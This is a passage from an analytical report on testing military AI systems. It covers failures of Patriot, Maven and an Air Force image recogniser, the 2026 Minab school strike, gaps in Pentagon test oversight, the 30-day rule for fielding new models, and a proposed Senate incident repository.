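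Their criticisms apply less to simple agents. Suppose the staff officer's agent can use only three tools and a fixed folder of reports, cannot create other agents, and starts each task with an empty memory. Testers can then list its sources, restart every trial from the same state, and apply the zero-failure bound to whole runs. Ordinary software checks can also catch many of its errors. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, eight fixed rules caught every instance of four of the six kinds of planted fault. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating envelope.

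Even with these restrictions, evaluators have to judge whether the agent's summaries and proposed options are sound. The restrictions also remove much of what makes an agent useful. Agent Network is meant to scan many changing systems continuously, so its evaluators cannot rely on a fixed folder. An agency could start with the simple version and add one tool, data source or form of memory at a time, retesting whole runs after each addition.

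## Records from operations and official audits

Even after careful testing at each stage, a fielded system will meet inputs that no tester chose. Records of what happened in those cases can show which gaps in the testing mattered. Few such records are public, and most of those are press reports without the underlying data.

### Systems that met unexpected inputs

The best-documented early case is the US Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war, because a Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises the board's findings. The evidence on two image recognisers is weaker. The evidence on the first, an experimental US Air Force program, comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, which Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Livingstone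 (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, repeats accuracy figures for the second, Maven, from 2024 press reports.

| System | What it was built or trained for | What arrived | What happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | A British Tornado jet that was not broadcasting its identity | The crew fired and killed both airmen | Official inquiry |
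| Air Force recogniser, 2021 | One missile, seen at an oblique angle by one sensor | Several missiles, seen from almost overhead by another sensor | It was right about 25% of the time and 90% confident | One general's remarks |
| Maven, 2024 figures | Military objects in images | Test images, some in poor conditions such as snow | It was right about 60% of the time, against 84% for analysts, and below 30% in poor conditions | Press reports without test data |

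Patriot classified targets using written rules rather than a learned model, but testers of AI systems can still learn from its failure. The board blamed a combination of factors, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's missing signal. A test set that covers every pair of these conditions might not include all four together. The crew also acted on the system's classification in what they believed was self-defence, so testing only the software would have missed part of the risk. About ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

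Simpson blamed the Air Force recogniser's errors on the wrong training data, which fits the weather and region tests described earlier. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from his account which change caused the errors. The recogniser's high confidence in these errors is more worrying, because a monitor that flags low-confidence detections would probably have flagged few of them, and a higher threshold would have removed few of them.

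Military Times also overstated the result when it retold the case, describing the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". Defense One had described a test of an experimental program. Neither article gives the number of images.

The Maven figures are hard to use without the threshold, the false-alarm rate and the mix of conditions. The 60% could be a clear-weather figure or an average that includes snowy images.

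The comparison with analysts does not show whether Maven helps them. If the percentages are shares of objects found, analysts miss 16% and Maven misses 40%. Together they would miss about 6% if their misses are independent. But if Maven finds only objects that the analysts also find, it can save time without improving their accuracy. The figures also predate the language model that Maven's users now have.

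Trials of software that proposes attacks have also had mixed results. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a trial in which AI wrote strike plans in seconds, but some were unworkable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a similar mix of useful output and invented detail. Any measure of the time saved should account for the time an officer spends finding the bad plans.

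### The 2026 Iran campaign

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that the command generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets with Maven in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven combined radar signals, images and electronic communications, then suggested which unit should strike each target and with what munitions.

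The number of targets measures output, and no error rate for the list appears to be public. One person reviewing a thousand targets a day, working around the clock, would have 86 seconds for each. Checking the whole list in an eight-hour shift would take about 21 analysts at ten minutes per target, or 250 at two hours per target.

On the first day, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

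The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public evidence is mainly journalists' accounts, largely from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises reporting by CNN, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

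| Reported cause | Account | Reported part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site | EconoTimes | None |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019, in a tool not linked to the target database | The Decoder | None |
| Officials bypassed warnings to recheck old intelligence | The New Arab | None; the targeting platform displayed the warnings |
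| Maven included the school among its recommended targets | EconoTimes | Direct, but the account does not identify which component was responsible |
| Some staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations | EconoTimes | Shared between the system and its users |
| Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | EconoTimes | None |

Early accounts played down the role of AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people had made the error. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in a partisan outlet, Bloomberg was reporting by October that the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true if people let the record go out of date, Maven passed it on and staff then trusted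 the recommendation.

No public account appears to report that an image recogniser mislabelled the building or that Claude invented the target. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision, but this was not an official finding.

If testers had scored Maven's recommendations against the database that held the outdated record, they would have counted the school as a correct answer. The record probably would not have looked unusual either, since it was a standard entry for a familiar kind of site and no enemy had tampered with it. A better test would be to plant outdated records of sites whose use has changed and count how many the system and its staff reject before a strike.

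### What incident records leave out

Most of these cases became public because people died or because an official chose to discuss them. When an analyst rejects a false target, the error may go unrecorded. If a detector misses a lorry, people may never learn that the lorry was there. Armed forces also classify many failures, with some reason, because an enemy could exploit a published weakness.

Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations, of which a share *e* are wrong. Analysts catch a share *c* of the errors, and a share *r* of the remainder become public. The expected number of public incidents is

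*I* = *N* *e* (1 − *c*) *r*

Two invented systems show how little *I* reveals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Errors that analysts catch | 95 (95%) | 15 (75%) |
| Errors that lead to a wrongful strike | 5 | 5 |
| Wrongful strikes that become public | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |

System A makes five times as many errors as System B, but the public sees one incident from each. System A also depends more on its analysts. If fatigue cut the analysts' detection rate from 95% to 90%, System A's wrongful strikes would double from five to ten.

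Recording near misses would make such differences measurable. When errors are rare and independent, the relative standard error of an error rate based on *n* errors is about 1/√*n*. The standard error is therefore about 45% of the rate with five wrongful strikes, but 10% with all 100 of System A's errors. The agency also needs to record the total number of recommendations, *N*, because 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations is ten times the error rate of 100 in 10,000.

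American rules have done little to fill these gaps. The Defense Department is exempt from the requirement that federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, according to a GAO study of generative AI. For another GAO report, on AI purchases, officials at Defense and three other agencies told auditors that they were not prepared to collect lessons from those purchases, including lessons about testing terms in contracts, because their policies did not require it.

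Even the Minab strike, which drew worldwide attention, has produced little official evidence. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Democratic senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

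### How much checking the Pentagon does

No public document appears to count the tests the Pentagon runs on its AI systems. GAO's October 2026 report comes closest, though it examines oversight rather than test results. Officials told auditors that the true number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 reported.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes a survey in GAO's report that asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after it was fielded, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, but it is a serious gap if even one office does not know whether anyone will monitor its system.

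Some problems would directly affect the two example systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That is 126 of the 378 reported uses per person, compared with about 38 at full staffing, though the ratio overstates the shortage of testers because the military services and agencies do much of the work themselves. But the council through which they share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the department's 64 responsible-AI tasks were unfinished in April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations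 to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has also shrunk. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services can still run tests, but those tests will get less independent scrutiny.

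Two studies of testing rules found gaps that more staff would not fix. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, 2026), GAO compared Pentagon test policies with leading practices, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending largely omitted them.

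Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The rules supported step-by-step delivery and general cybersecurity, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing model versions, detecting declining performance and deciding when to retrain. A programme office could therefore follow the rules for the vehicle detector without deciding what drop in performance should trigger a new test. Supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps, but programme offices must find and interpret it themselves.

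### Fielding new models within 30 days

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, within 30 days of their release. In June, NSPM-11 set a similar timetable for new models. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not imposed by law. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, the board may be able to waive some of the directive's testing rules.

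Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also leads to deaths. According to Breaking Defense (2026), they say that more precise decisions would reduce civilian and friendly-fire casualties, and that AI could help deter a war with China. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that the Pentagon had to remove many old barriers.

The argument that early fielding saves lives depends on numbers that agencies rarely have. Suppose a detector would save two soldiers a month by revealing ambushes, so that 12 soldiers would die during six more months of testing. If those tests would remove a 5% chance of an error that kills 150 civilians, skipping them would cause 7.5 deaths on average, fewer than the 12 it would prevent. If the chance is 10%, skipping them would cause 15 deaths on average, more than it would prevent. Estimating that chance takes evidence, and the risk falls on people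 other than those who benefit from early fielding.

Supporters can also argue that use generates evidence no laboratory can, because real operations supply the true operational profile, real enemies and officers under real pressure. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the Minab strike, but these changes followed a disaster. Use produces evidence reliably only if someone records the outputs, finds out what was true and has the authority to withdraw the system.

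Kane and Chaudhry argue that compressing evaluation into 30 days is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failure modes nobody has mapped and then stop using it. They also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer too much. The reported overconfidence in Maven fits this second warning. Both problems can occur in the same force, because operators without good information about a model's errors cannot know when to rely on it.

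The amount of testing an agency can do in 30 days depends on what it has prepared. If 20 analysts each graded six of the language model's summaries an hour, eight hours a day, for 21 working days, they would grade about 20,000 summaries. If they found no failures, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below about 0.015%, provided the questions represented real use and the graders missed nothing. That would be strong evidence of reliability on routine summaries, but the agency would need the folders, answer lists and analysts ready on the first day.

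The same 30 days would provide much less evidence about attacks, long-running agents or the behaviour of a whole headquarters. In its SABER programme, DARPA plans nine months for a single exercise against one vehicle. Evaluators also have more suppliers to cover, because in May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a model every two months, evaluators would have 48 models to assess in a year, or four at any one time. Kane and Chaudhry report no matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

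The critics are therefore right that 30 days is too short for targeting and other high-consequence uses, but it could be enough for a narrow role in which a trained officer checks every answer against the source documents. As with agents, an agency could start with that role and widen it as results came in, provided it kept staff from using the model for other work in the meantime.

### The Senate's proposed incident repository

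The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law and specify criteria for verifying and testing autonomous weapons and military AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

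The draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository had existed before the Iran campaign, it might have included cases in which staff found out-of-date records in time. Its value would depend on whether operators reported mistakes that embarrassed their own units. It would also need the number of times each system was used, so that analysts could calculate rates, and a classified section for weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

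A committee has approved these provisions, but they do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The full Senate and the House of Representatives must agree on a final text, which could drop or change them. If the provisions become law, Congress will have given the test office more work in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.
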